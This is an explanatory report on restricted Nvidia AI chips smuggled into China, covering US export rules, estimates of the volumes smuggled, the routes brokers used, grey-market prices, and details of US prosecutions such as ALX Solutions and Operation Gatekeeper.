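# How many restricted Nvidia GPUs have been smuggled into China, and what the prosecutions show

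## What counts as smuggling an Nvidia chip into China?

The American company Nvidia designs the graphics processing units (GPUs) that developers use to train and run most artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of the most powerful of these chips to China because it fears they would speed up Chinese military and AI development. Many have reached China anyway. Prosecutors and reporters have traced some through brokers, data-centre operators and front companies (firms that buy in their own name to hide the real buyer) in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Taiwan and elsewhere. Nobody has counted the rest, so national totals are estimates, which differ partly because they measure different things.

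Whether a chip counts as smuggled depends as much on the date it crossed the border as on its model. The list of restricted chips has changed several times in four years, and the H20 went from lawful to restricted and back between April and July 2025.

### The rules since October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, released the first broad rule on advanced AI chips on 7 October 2022, according to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The rule restricted chips based on how fast they calculate and how fast they exchange data with other chips. The main chip affected was the A100, a 2020 model that Chinese firms had been free to buy until then. They had probably bought about 198,000 of them, according to *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an estimate by the newsletter ChinaTalk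 of the total AI computing power available to China.

Nvidia responded with two chips for the Chinese market, the A800 and H800. They calculated about as fast as the A100 and the newer H100 but exchanged data more slowly, which kept them outside the rule. They remained outside it for a year, during which Chinese customers acquired roughly 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s.

BIS ended those sales in October 2023 with much stricter limits on arithmetic speed. Nvidia designed another chip to fit, the H20, with about 15% of the arithmetic power of its contemporary, the H200, but unusually fast memory. Chinese buyers took around 1.5 million H20s before April 2025, when the Commerce Department demanded a licence for that chip too. NVIDIA (2025) reported no H20 sales at all to customers based in China in the quarter that ended on 27 July. Washington lifted the restriction that same month, but the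 trade did not simply resume, because Beijing then restricted H20 imports, as Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) notes. (Epoch AI is a research group that tracks computing power and AI progress.)

The US next loosened its controls on a much stronger chip, the H200. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell it to approved customers in China if 25% of the proceeds went to the United States, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). BIS turned the announcement into a rule on 15 January 2026. Until then, BIS had applied a presumption of refusal to applications to send such chips to China. Under the new rule, published in the Federal Register (2026), it reviews applications case by case if the chip falls below a performance ceiling and the exporter meets a list of conditions. For instance, shipments of a product to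 China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers have received, and an independent US laboratory must test samples before export.

The ceiling is a score of 21,000 in "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's peak rate of operations by the number of bits in each operation. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) lists the H200 at 15,832 and the B200, from Nvidia's next generation, at 36,000, so the rule made only the older generation eligible for sale to China. Nvidia asked for permission to sell its newer chips there, but the Trump administration never gave it, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

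The January rule covers only exports from the United States. The old presumption of refusal still applies to chips that are already abroad. Sending an H200 from a Malaysian data centre to Shenzhen without a licence in 2026 is a violation, even though Nvidia could have shipped an identical chip to an approved buyer there.

On 19 November 2026, a further BIS rule added licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exclusion for buyers headquartered in the United States. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS cited the risk of diversion, the step at which a chip leaves the lawful supply chain and heads for China. During the years the existing estimates cover, therefore, a company in Singapore or Malaysia with no Chinese parent could generally buy these chips without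 a US licence, so much of the first leg of a smuggling route looked like ordinary trade.

### What has happened to H200 sales

On 24 February 2026, David Peters, the Commerce Department's assistant secretary for export enforcement, told a House committee that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China (Bloomberg, *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, 2026). As a rule of thumb, then, any H200 in China before that date had arrived without a US licence. In mid-July more Chinese buyers had US approval, but deliveries were still negligible, according to *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026).

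The first H200 deliveries went to ByteDance and Tencent in August. By then the obstacle was the Chinese government, which was granting import licences one case at a time. The US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, but most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. In the quarter to 25 October, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China. On 17 November, Colette Kress, then interim chief executive, told investors that Nvidia was no longer shipping these products to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). She gave no reason. Jensen Huang, who has since returned as chief executive, was still arguing for sales to China in early December, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has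 argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026).

Meanwhile, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in an early November Reuters report, which CNA published as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Nvidia's $2.4 billion in revenue seems too low for a stockpile that size. It works out to $4,000 per chip, when dealers in China a year earlier were asking about $300,000 for a server with eight of them. So either Nvidia recorded most of the stockpile in another quarter, or it has not recorded it as a sale to China, or the 600,000 figure is wrong.

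If the licences are in order, none of these chips is smuggled in the sense used here. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so under those rules the 600,000 have already arrived. Moving a chip from Hong Kong to its licensed buyer on the mainland without Beijing's approval would break Chinese import rules but not US export rules. Three people also told Reuters that small quantities had moved through intermediaries and indirect routes, and it is unclear whether those shipments broke US rules.

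### Chips and H100-equivalents

The smuggling cases mainly involve two generations of Nvidia data-centre chips. Hopper includes the H100, H200, H800 and H20, and its successor, Blackwell, includes the B200 and B300. The A100 and A800 come from the generation before Hopper, and Rubin is the generation after Blackwell.

Researchers convert chip counts to H100-equivalents (H100e) because a plain count would treat an A100 from 2020 the same as a B200 from 2025. They divide a chip's peak speed with 8-bit numbers, a common format in AI work, by that of an H100. A B200 is about 2.5 H100e, so 1,000 B200s, or 125 of the eight-GPU servers in which dealers usually sell them, are about 2,500 H100e, while 1,000 H20s are about 150. The table combines these ratios, taken or worked out from the ChinaTalk and National Law Review figures, with the rules above.

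| Chip | Generation | H100e per chip | Sales to China under US rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | before Hopper | 0.32 | free until October 2022 |
| A800 | before Hopper | 0.32 | free until October 2023 |
| H800 | Hopper | 1 | free until October 2023 |
| H20 | Hopper | 0.15 | free until April 2025; restriction lifted July 2025 |
| H100, H200 | Hopper | 1 | barred; case-by-case licences possible since January 2026 |
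| B200 | Blackwell | about 2.5 | barred throughout |

The unit is crude, as ChinaTalk concedes, because it ignores memory and software. The H20 scores 0.15 but is arguably better than an H100 at inference, which means running a finished model for users. The conversion rates are also slightly inconsistent. The official performance scores above imply 2.3 for the B200, not 2.5, probably because different versions of the chip have different ratings. That discrepancy is small compared with the uncertainty about how many chips there are.

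The choice of unit can change how much smuggling appears to have grown, though. Epoch AI estimates that the number of chips smuggled into China rose by about two thirds, from 169,000 in 2024 to 280,000 in 2025. Measured in H100e, the same estimate roughly tripled, from 159,000 to 480,000, because the 2025 chips were more powerful on average. Epoch AI estimates that about half of them were Blackwells, while the 2024 chips were mostly Hoppers with some A100s. Comparing one team's chip count with another's H100e figure can therefore make compatible estimates seem to disagree.

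### Stocks, flows and intervals

The yearly numbers above are flows, meaning the number of smuggled chips that arrive in a period. The stock is the number of smuggled chips in China on a given date. News reports often confuse the two. A flow for 2024 will look small next to a stock at the end of 2025.

Here the stock and the flow are closely tied, because the stock was close to nothing at the start of 2024. *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives a rough guess of hundreds of restricted chips entering China in 2023, and plausibly the low thousands. Chinese firms could still legally buy the H800 for most of that year, so they had little reason to buy smuggled chips. The stock at the end of 2025 is therefore roughly two years of flow. Strictly, it is a running total of arrivals, since ChinaTalk,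 for one, doesn't subtract chips that have since burned out.

ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both get their totals from Monte Carlo simulation. They assign a range of plausible values to each uncertain input, such as the number of dealers or the share of smuggling that is never discovered. They then draw one value at random from each range, calculate the total, and repeat. ChinaTalk did this 200,000 times. Half of the simulated totals are above the median and half are below it. The 90% interval leaves out the lowest 5% and the highest 5%.

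Epoch AI's median estimate of the 2025 flow is 480,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 189,000 to 1.29 million. The top of the interval is much further from the median than the bottom is, but the ratios are similar. The true figure could be about 2.5 times smaller than the median or 2.7 times larger. All of these estimates are most naturally read as a central guess that may be wrong by some factor in either direction.

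This interval comes from the researchers' judgement about each input, not from the size of a sample, as a poll's margin of error does. If they picked a range badly, the interval will be off too, and running more simulations won't fix it.

Epoch AI's yearly medians of 169,000 and 280,000 chips add up to 449,000, but its median for the two years together is 466,000. These figures are consistent because each year's distribution has a long upper tail, meaning a small chance of a very large total. Adding two such distributions gives a median higher than the sum of their medians.

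### Where the boundary runs

The estimates count chips that someone physically moved into China in breach of US rules. Those rules still apply after the first sale, so sending a chip on to China from a third country requires a licence, just as exporting it there from California does.

The count excludes chips bought lawfully, even if BIS later restricted the model. An H800 that reached Shanghai in the summer of 2023 is still a legal import, but one that arrived in 2024 without a licence was smuggled. The count also excludes chips that never reached China. Epoch AI drops diversion attempts that are known to have failed, and it gives less weight to cases where chips have gone missing but nobody has shown that they reached China. Most of the allegations behind its estimate have not come before a court, so many of the chips in the totals are counted as smuggled based on claims by prosecutors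 or reporters, without a verdict.

The other large exclusion is computing that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad, such as those in Johor. Even if a rental breaks export rules, the chip itself never enters China. For years BIS advised that providing computing capacity as a service fell outside its export rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The November 2026 rule now requires licences for much of this business, and The National Law Review reports that BIS considers some of it to have been unlawful since 2023.

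The people who break American law to get the chips out have reason to hide. The dealers who resell them in Shenzhen can advertise, because selling an export-controlled chip inside China is not illegal. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors on Chinese online marketplaces and spoke to 25 of them. Researchers can count such vendors and ask how much each one sells, which gives them evidence beyond the criminal cases. This method misses companies that import chips without a dealer.

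Within these limits, the leading estimate is from Epoch AI, which puts the total smuggled into China by the end of 2025 at about 660,000 H100 equivalents, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

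## How does a restricted chip reach a buyer in China?

Nvidia ships its data-centre chips to server makers such as Dell and Supermicro, which build them into complete machines, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Underground Network* (2024). The server makers sell those machines to cloud companies and AI developers, sometimes through several layers of distributors and resellers. Most smuggled chips start out in this lawful supply chain, and someone further down it sends them to China.

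### What each company in the chain can see

Nvidia knows which server maker received a chip. On a large order it often knows the stated customer too, because the buyer, the server maker and Nvidia negotiate together (Grunewald and Fist, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, 2025). Nvidia knows much less after the sale. A spokesman told the New York Times in August 2024 that "we cannot track products after they are sold", but said Nvidia would act against any customer it found breaking the rules (Swanson and Fu, *With smugglers and front companies, China is skirting US AI bans*).

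The server maker knows the name on the order and where it delivered the machines. Industry sources told the Journal that it can see little if the customer then sends the machines elsewhere. Server makers also often order more chips than they need, in case demand jumps or production goes wrong, so some may have spare stock. Grunewald and Fist cite a smuggler who claimed to get thousands of chips from companies like Dell and Supermicro through friendly sales staff. Both companies say they comply with export controls, but US prosecutors have since charged several Supermicro employees with diverting servers on a far larger scale.

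A shopkeeper in Shenzhen may know only his own supplier. One seller, Wu, told the Washington Post that his chips came from Hong Kong but apparently didn't know where they had been before that, according to Tom's Hardware's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*.

US law gives companies limited reason to check more carefully where their chips end up. An exporter faces criminal penalties only for a wilful violation. BIS can impose civil penalties without proving that the company knew of the violation, but it is reportedly reluctant to do so. Grunewald and Fist conclude that companies have an incentive to learn as little as possible about who ends up with their chips. But Nvidia has said that illicit trade would burden its business, which is plausible because rampant smuggling could lead the US government to close more foreign markets to the company.

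The US government also sees little of the chain. In 2025 BIS had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, and Chinese law and a US-China agreement reportedly limit what it can investigate inside China. Many of the chips never pass through an American port. Factories in Taiwan make them, and they travel around Asia until they reach a customer, as the Times reporter Ana Swanson explained in Marketplace's *Inside China's "superchip" black market* (2024). The countries along the way mostly have no duty to enforce US rules. Lawyers told the Journal that a student who carried Nvidia chips out of Singapore in his luggage had not broken Singaporean law.

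### Two ways out

One route relies on many small purchases. A broker or buyer sets up front companies in places like Singapore, Malaysia, Vietnam or Taiwan, and each buys a small number of chips from a distributor or server maker. Setting up a front company online takes hours or days and costs a few thousand dollars, but an investigator may need years to expose it. A Singapore broker known as "Brother Jiang" told the Journal, "We don't do big orders. That would be too conspicuous." His clients included AI companies, research institutions and resellers.

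Getting chips across the border can be simple. The student in Singapore, whom Jiang's network supplied, packed six chips among his clothes and earned $100 for each. In March 2024, a merchant in Shenzhen received 20 Nvidia GPUs from Singapore and 40 from an exporter in Taiwan. The merchant said they were A100s, but the customs filings, which the Journal saw, did not name the model. Other sellers relabel shipments as tea or toys. People in the trade told the Financial Times that merchants in Malaysia, Japan and Indonesia often send servers to Hong Kong and then take them over the border to Shenzhen.

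The other route starts with a large purchase by a firm that presents itself as a cloud provider, a business that rents out computing. A cloud provider has a legitimate reason to buy thousands of chips, so a large order raises fewer questions. Reporters and officials have examined whether Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, used this route. The main obstacle is the end-use check, an inspection to confirm that exported goods are where the buyer said they would be.

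Smugglers have reportedly found two ways to get past inspections. In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that some of them copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China and stuck them on other machines before an inspection (Allen (2025), in *DeepSeek*, written testimony to a House committee). A year later the same site reported that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, was developing a model on smuggled Blackwells. Data centres in countries that could lawfully buy the chips had installed them, passed inspection, then dismantled them and shipped them to China, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025). That account rests on unnamed sources, but if it is right, Nvidia and BIS can learn little from a passed inspection about where a chip is a month later.

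Smugglers may also bring loose modules or cards into China for assembly into servers there. Grunewald and Fist suggest this because Chinese retailers have advertised Chinese-built machines containing banned Nvidia chips.

### A $120 million order, step by step

The deal described in most detail combines features of both routes. The Information's *Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling to China Becomes an Industry* (2024) reports that an electric appliance company in eastern China wanted to buy 300 servers, each with eight H100s, for $120 million. US rules barred the sale, so the company went to a chip broker in Malaysia instead of an authorised distributor.

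The broker, who called himself William, first had the buyer set up a Malaysian front company with no visible link to its Chinese parent. According to Grunewald and Fist's summary of the article, he also helped set up a website and an email address for it. The order was large enough to require an on-site inspection by Nvidia staff to check that the equipment was properly installed. William rented space in a Malaysian data centre to house the servers for the inspection. Some weeks later the servers left for China.

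The inspection threshold seems to have raised costs more than it blocked sales. William had to pay for a few weeks of data-centre space, a small expense on a $120 million order. The threshold may also explain why brokers like Jiang prefer to stay small.

The deal works out to $400,000 per server, or $50,000 per H100 including its share of the rest of the machine. The server price is about a third higher than the lowest prices the Journal found that summer, which were about $300,000. The order is for 2,400 H100e, so about 275 deals of this size would add up to Epoch AI's central estimate of 660,000.

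No court has examined this account. It comes from a reporter who interviewed eight smugglers, several Nvidia employees and authorised distributors, and reviewed procurement documents. The reporter doesn't name the buyer and gives only the broker's first name, so people outside the site can't easily check the account. But the mechanics match what other reporters heard separately, and the price is close to that of another large deal from the same year.

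### What reporters found in 2023 and 2024

Press reports from 2023 described small deals, tens of chips at a time and mostly A100s. These deals are weak evidence of smuggling, since Chinese companies could have stockpiled A100s before the October 2022 ban. An H100 in China is stronger evidence, because Nvidia never officially shipped any there before the ban, which took effect before the chip went on general sale.

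By the middle of 2024 the trade was much more open. The Journal counted more than 70 online distributors. Many of those it verified said they could get dozens of high-end chips a month, and most took advance orders for delivery within weeks. The reporters confirmed purchases with Chinese buyers and looked at transaction records, customs filings and photographs. They judged the market small compared with Nvidia's worldwide sales, with enough chips for a start-up or a university laboratory but far too few for a big technology company.

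A month later the New York Times looked at the physical market in Shenzhen. According to Epoch AI, the reporters found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell the chips and spoke to 11 of them. One vendor promised delivery in two weeks. Another said companies came to him for 200 or 300 chips at a time. A third said he had recently shipped servers with more than 2,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips from Hong Kong to the mainland. He showed photographs and a message in which his supplier arranged the April delivery for $103 million.

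That is roughly $50,000 per chip, almost exactly William's price. Two reporters with different sources heard about the same price for a large order, which makes it less likely that the brokers were just repeating other brokers' boasts, although both could have been quoting the going rate.

The 70 distributors and the 100 shops probably overlap a good deal, because many of the Journal's online distributors also ran shops in Shenzhen or Beijing. Adding the two figures would overcount the sellers.

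The Times investigation also drew on more than 85 interviews, corporate records and visits to companies in three cities. Its strongest evidence may be the buyers' procurement documents. C4ADS, a Washington non-profit, searched these with the Times and identified 12 state-affiliated Chinese organisations that had bought restricted Nvidia chips since October 2022. The Journal's search of such documents found that Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences were among the main buyers and that some purchases were H100s. The buyers wrote these records for their own administrations and had no obvious reason to invent a purchase, though the quantities were limited.

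Accounts of The Information's reporting on large brokers differ. Allen says that its reporters spoke to participants in eight separate H100 smuggling networks, and that each provided evidence of completed deals worth more than $100 million. Grunewald and Fist, describing the same article, mention only interviews with eight smugglers. Allen's account would mean at least $800 million in deals, or around 16,000 H100s at William's price. Epoch AI's list of known cases has only two brokers of this size besides the Times' $103 million vendor: William, with 2,400 chips, and Mike, with 4,800.

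### How the H20 ban raised demand

In April 2025 the United States restricted the H20, the strongest Nvidia data-centre chip that Chinese firms could still buy lawfully. In May several Chinese distributors began selling the far more powerful B200 to companies that supply data centres for Chinese AI groups, according to Export Compliance Daily's *$1 Billion of Advanced Nvidia Chips Smuggled to China Earlier This Year* (2025), which summarises a Financial Times investigation published that July. The Financial Times estimated that at least $1 billion of restricted chips entered China in the three months after the H20 restriction.

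According to Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*, the newspaper's reporters worked from sales contracts, company documents and people with direct knowledge of the deals. A contract is better evidence than a shopkeeper's claim, but it does not prove delivery. The reporters also saw pictures on Chinese social media of boxes with Supermicro and Asus logos. Both manufacturers denied knowing how the products reached China, and the newspaper did not accuse them of involvement. Nvidia said it had "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and that building data centres from smuggled parts made no technical or economic sense, because Nvidia would not service them.

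Close to $400 million of the total came from one seller, Gate of the Era, a company in Anhui province that sold racks of B200s assembled by Supermicro. It was founded in February 2025, when the industry was already speculating about limits on the H20, according to the Indian magazine Swarajya. The company had links to a Shanghai firm, China Century, which denied having procured Nvidia chips and said it worked on "smart city" projects.

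The ban cut off legal imports of the H20, which had totaled almost $18 billion since the chip's launch in 2024. Epoch AI counts those imports as about 220,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). They arrived over four or five quarters, so the average was roughly 45,000 to 55,000 H100e per quarter. The Financial Times traced $1 billion of smuggled chips in the first three months after the ban. Epoch AI converts that to about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100e, assuming 55% were B200s. This smuggling may therefore have replaced most of the arithmetic speed lost in those months, though the comparison leaves out the H20's strength at inference.

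The timing supports the view that the H20 ban drove demand, but the ban is not the only explanation. Blackwell chips had gone on sale only a few months earlier, so some buyers would have sought B200s in spring 2025 even without the ban. Gate of the Era was also in business two months before the ban, although its founders may have been betting on it. Demand on the grey market appeared to fall when Washington lifted the restriction in July, which is some evidence that the ban had driven it, but Epoch AI could not establish whether demand recovered after Beijing imposed its own curbs on the H20.

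### What smuggled chips cost

In July 2024 sellers typically quoted the Journal's reporters $22,500 for an A100 and $32,400 for an H100, which usually cost about $10,000 and $25,000. Those prices had more than halved in a year because supply had steadied and panic buying had eased. Grunewald and Fist compared several press reports from the period and concluded that smuggled chips cost little more than the same chips in the United States.

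The Chinese price of a server with eight B300s, the top Blackwell model, has risen since late 2025. It was about 4 million yuan then and 7 million by April 2026, compared with around $550,000 in the United States, according to a Reuters report relayed by The Next Web (2026). The Financial Times found prices above 8 million yuan in mid-2026, compared with about $400,000 in the United States, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*. In November 2026, sellers in Shenzhen quoted the Washington Post $3 million to $3.4 million.

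| Date | Product | Price in China | US price | Ratio | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | one A100 | $22,500 | about $10,000 | 2.3 | The Wall Street Journal |
| July 2024 | one H100 | $32,400 | about $25,000 | 1.3 | The Wall Street Journal |
| late 2025 | B300 server | about $570,000 | about $550,000 | 1.0 | The Next Web |
| April 2026 | B300 server | about $1 million | about $550,000 | 1.8 | The Next Web |
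| mid-2026 | B300 server | about $1.1 million | about $400,000 | 2.8 | TechSpot |
| November 2026 | B300 server | $3–3.4 million | $500,000–600,000 | 5–6 | Tom's Hardware |

The ratios are rough because sources disagree on the US price. Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China's Grey Market* (2026), which reposts a blog's account of a South China Morning Post report, gives a similar Chinese price but puts American servers at $770,000 to $1.2 million, depending on the manufacturer. That would lower the latest ratio to between 2.5 and 4, so the servers would still cost much more in China.

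Industry sources told Reuters that a crackdown on smuggling had dried up supply while Chinese technology companies wanted more computing power, according to The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*. Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* reports that servers with older A100 chips roughly tripled in price to as much as 600,000 yuan ($82,000) by June 2026. Then in November, the new US rule made it harder for Chinese firms to rent computing abroad, and Nvidia reportedly asked its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia.

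The low prices of 2024 and 2025 matter more for the national estimates than the recent spike. Smuggled servers cost about the same as legal ones in those years, which suggests that chips were arriving fast enough to satisfy buyers willing to use the black market. Prices don't show how many such buyers there were. Many large Chinese companies avoid holding restricted chips on their own books for fear of US sanctions, which would have kept demand, and so prices, down.

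### What reporters could not check

Sellers' claims about stock are the weakest part of the evidence. In late 2024 Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese websites and found 132 listings for restricted chips, 57 for servers and 75 for individual cards. Some sellers on one of the sites, the forum Baidu Tieba, said how much stock they had. Server sellers claimed about 1,200 GPUs each on average and card sellers about 400. Multiplying these averages by all the listings gives the total that Grunewald and Fist report, just under 100,000 chips. This assumes that sellers who gave no figure had as much stock as those who did. Grunewald and Fist call the data patchy and probably unreliable, and the sellers who spoke to the Journal a few months earlier had claimed at most dozens of chips in stock.

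Several sellers may also be offering the same goods. When the Washington Post's correspondent asked Wu for a B300 server, he made a few calls and came back with a price. Another shop could have called the same supplier, and a reporter who visited both would have found two sellers offering the same server. In Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's restricted AI servers advertised for $3 million in China*, people in the trade warn that many of those advertising servers online in November 2026 could be middlemen or scammers.

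Accounts of the large deals may also overlap. Supermicro servers featured heavily in the Financial Times investigation, and US prosecutors later alleged that Supermicro employees had diverted servers during the same months. Epoch AI could not tell how many chips appear in both accounts.

Counterfeits are probably less of a concern. The Journal and experts consulted by the Times thought faking such advanced chips would be extremely difficult, although a seller could pass off refurbished older chips as new. Listing a chip the seller doesn't have is much easier, and Grunewald and Fist think at least some of the listings they found were fake.

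Refurbishment also makes smuggled chips harder to count, because a chip that is repaired and resold in China passes through the market twice after crossing the border once. GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), for which the hardware review channel travelled through Asia to meet middlemen and users, found independent repair shops in China that salvage parts from dead boards of banned GPUs.

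## What have the smaller US prosecutions established?

Reporters in Shenzhen had to take much of what sellers told them on trust, but criminal investigators can read bank records and private messages, and sometimes they seize the chips. By mid-November 2026, US authorities had charged seventeen defendants in six separate chip-smuggling investigations, according to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice Departments summarised in Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026). The case over Supermicro servers is by far the largest in dollar value. The other five range from a guilty plea over $160 million in chips to a conspiracy that apparently moved no chips.

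### What prosecutors have to prove

The main law behind these cases is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which requires prosecutors to prove wilfulness. In the first of the six cases to become public, prosecutors accused two people of "knowingly and willfully" sending GPUs to China without a licence, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Chinese Nationals Used US Firm to Illegally Export Chip Tech to China* (2025). American courts generally read "willfully" to mean that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful. A dealer who sells servers to a Malaysian customer and sincerely believes they will stay in Malaysia has not committed this crime, even if the servers are in Shenzhen a month later.

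Prosecutors therefore look for signs of concealment. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes the plainest so far, which come from court records. In March 2024 Matthew Kelly, a marketing executive from New York, allegedly sent his business partner Stanley Yi Zheng a draft pitch for people who could help move Nvidia GPUs to Chinese buyers. Zheng allegedly replied 28 minutes later, "DO NOT MENTION ANYTHING ABOUT CHINA," and explained that any mention would draw the US government's attention to an embargo violation. If the messages are genuine, it would be hard for Zheng to claim that he didn't know the rules.

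The same case is nearly useless for counting smuggled chips, because both of the group's known orders fell through. Attempting or conspiring to export chips illegally is also a crime, so prosecutors can win a conviction without showing that any GPUs reached China. They often know much more about the defendants' intentions than about actual deliveries.

How far to trust a figure also depends on the stage the case has reached. A criminal complaint needs only an agent's sworn statement and a judge's finding of probable cause. An indictment needs the vote of a grand jury, which normally hears only the government's side. A guilty plea is much stronger evidence because the defendant admits the conduct and risks prison, although the two sides negotiate the admitted facts and no jury tests them. A seizure proves that particular chips existed and that somebody was moving them, but those chips did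 not reach China and have to be subtracted from the count.

### ALX Solutions

Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, both 28, ran ALX Solutions from El Monte, near Los Angeles. In August 2025 federal authorities arrested them on a complaint alleging that they had exported "tens of millions of dollars' worth" of AI chips to China, according to the Justice Department's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint*.

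The Sun Malaysia reported that, according to the agent's affidavit, ALX bought more than 200 H100s from Supermicro between August 2023 and July 2024 and falsely declared that the customers were in Singapore and Japan. ALX received $1 million from a company in China in January 2024. Other payments came from firms in Hong Kong and China, and none came from the freight forwarders that arranged the shipping. This mismatch between the payers and the supposed buyers is the main sign in the affidavit that the chips were going to China.

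The figures in the ALX case don't fit together well. Two hundred H100s would cost about $7 million at $35,000 each, which is roughly what an H100 and its share of the server cost in the later Earthmade case. But a single ALX invoice from 2023, made out to a customer in Singapore, was for $28.5 million, enough to buy about 800 GPUs at the same price. Either the 200 H100s were only part of what ALX shipped, or the invoice did not match the goods, which would not be surprising in a case about false paperwork.

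The ALX case has probably produced a conviction. A Chinese national living in Southern California pleaded guilty to conspiracy in Los Angeles on 16 January (Clough, 2026, *Calif. Resident Pleads Guilty To Shipping AI Chips To China*). On 12 June, a federal court in California imposed a sentence of one year and one day (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*). The court, the defendant's residence and the phrase "tens of millions of dollars" all match the ALX case, so the defendant was presumably Geng or Yang. The statutory maximum for the original charge was 20 years.

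### Janford Realtor

On 19 November 2025 agents arrested four people over exports by Janford Realtor of Tampa, Florida. Despite its name, the company had never taken part in a property deal, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025). Prosecutors allege that Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li used the company as a front to buy GPUs, that Brian Raymond supplied them through his electronics company in Alabama, and that Jing Chen joined the conspiracy.

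The chips in this case are unusually easy to count because prosecutors listed four exports and said what happened to each. In the first two, 400 A100s reached China through Malaysia and Thailand between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped the other two, which involved ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers with H100s and 50 separate H200s.

An A100 counts as 0.32 H100e, so the 400 that allegedly arrived come to about 130 H100e. If each supercomputer held eight GPUs, the stopped shipments would have added another 130 H100e. The authorities would then have caught about half of the computing power this group tried to send, a much higher share than anyone supposes for the trade as a whole.

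The defendants received more than $3.89 million in wire transfers from China. That is about $9,700 for each of the 400 A100s, close to the chip's usual US price of $10,000. The transfers would therefore have covered little more than the delivered chips, though prosecutors describe them as funding the whole scheme.

None of this is an admission, and in December 2026 EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) still described the Tampa accusations as allegations. Across the five cases it covered, the article also reported guilty pleas, judgments and one ruling that excluded key evidence, but it did not say which case the ruling affected. Such a ruling could weaken a prosecution without showing much about whether the chips had arrived.

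### Operation Gatekeeper

Of the smaller cases, the one in Houston has the best evidence. Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities, and prosecutors made the pleas public two months later. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others "exported and attempted to export" at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. More than $50 million in wire transfers from China helped pay for the chips.

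Hsu bought the chips from a supplier in North Carolina, according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025), a public radio report. He and his associates lied on the shipping papers, describing the goods as adapter modules, for example. GPUs labelled this way can leave the country without anyone asking whether they need a licence. In the Malaysian cases, by contrast, the papers correctly described a server but misstated who would end up with it.

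Prosecutors also charged two men who have not admitted anything. They allege that workers for Fanyue Gong, the owner of a New York technology company, removed Nvidia's labels from GPUs in American warehouses and replaced them with labels for an invented company, "SANDKYAN". Benlin Yuan ran the Virginia subsidiary of a large Beijing IT company. He allegedly helped recruit people to inspect the relabelled GPUs for a Hong Kong logistics company and agreed to tell them not to say the goods were going to China. When the authorities detained one shipment, Yuan allegedly helped work out a story to get it released. Agents arrested both men in late 2025.

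It is less clear how much of the $160 million reached China. The US attorney in Houston, Nicholas Ganjei, said investigators had seized millions of dollars' worth of GPUs and stopped about $100 million more from going overseas. If that $100 million is part of the $160 million, which includes attempted exports, at most $60 million left the US. If it is separate, nearly all of the $160 million may have. CyberScoop, a security news site, reported from the plea agreement that Hao Global sold $160 million in Nvidia chips to Chinese businesses, which supports the higher figure, though a seller can have a contract for chips it never delivers. The roughly $50 million that came from China fits the lower figure better, but buyers can pay through accounts elsewhere.

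At $35,000 per GPU, $60 million would buy about 1,700 chips and $160 million about 4,500. Both models count as 1 H100e, so the H100e figures are the same. If Hsu bought loose GPUs at about $25,000 each, the usual American price of an H100 in 2024, the counts would be 40% higher. Some of the chips went to places other than China and Hong Kong.

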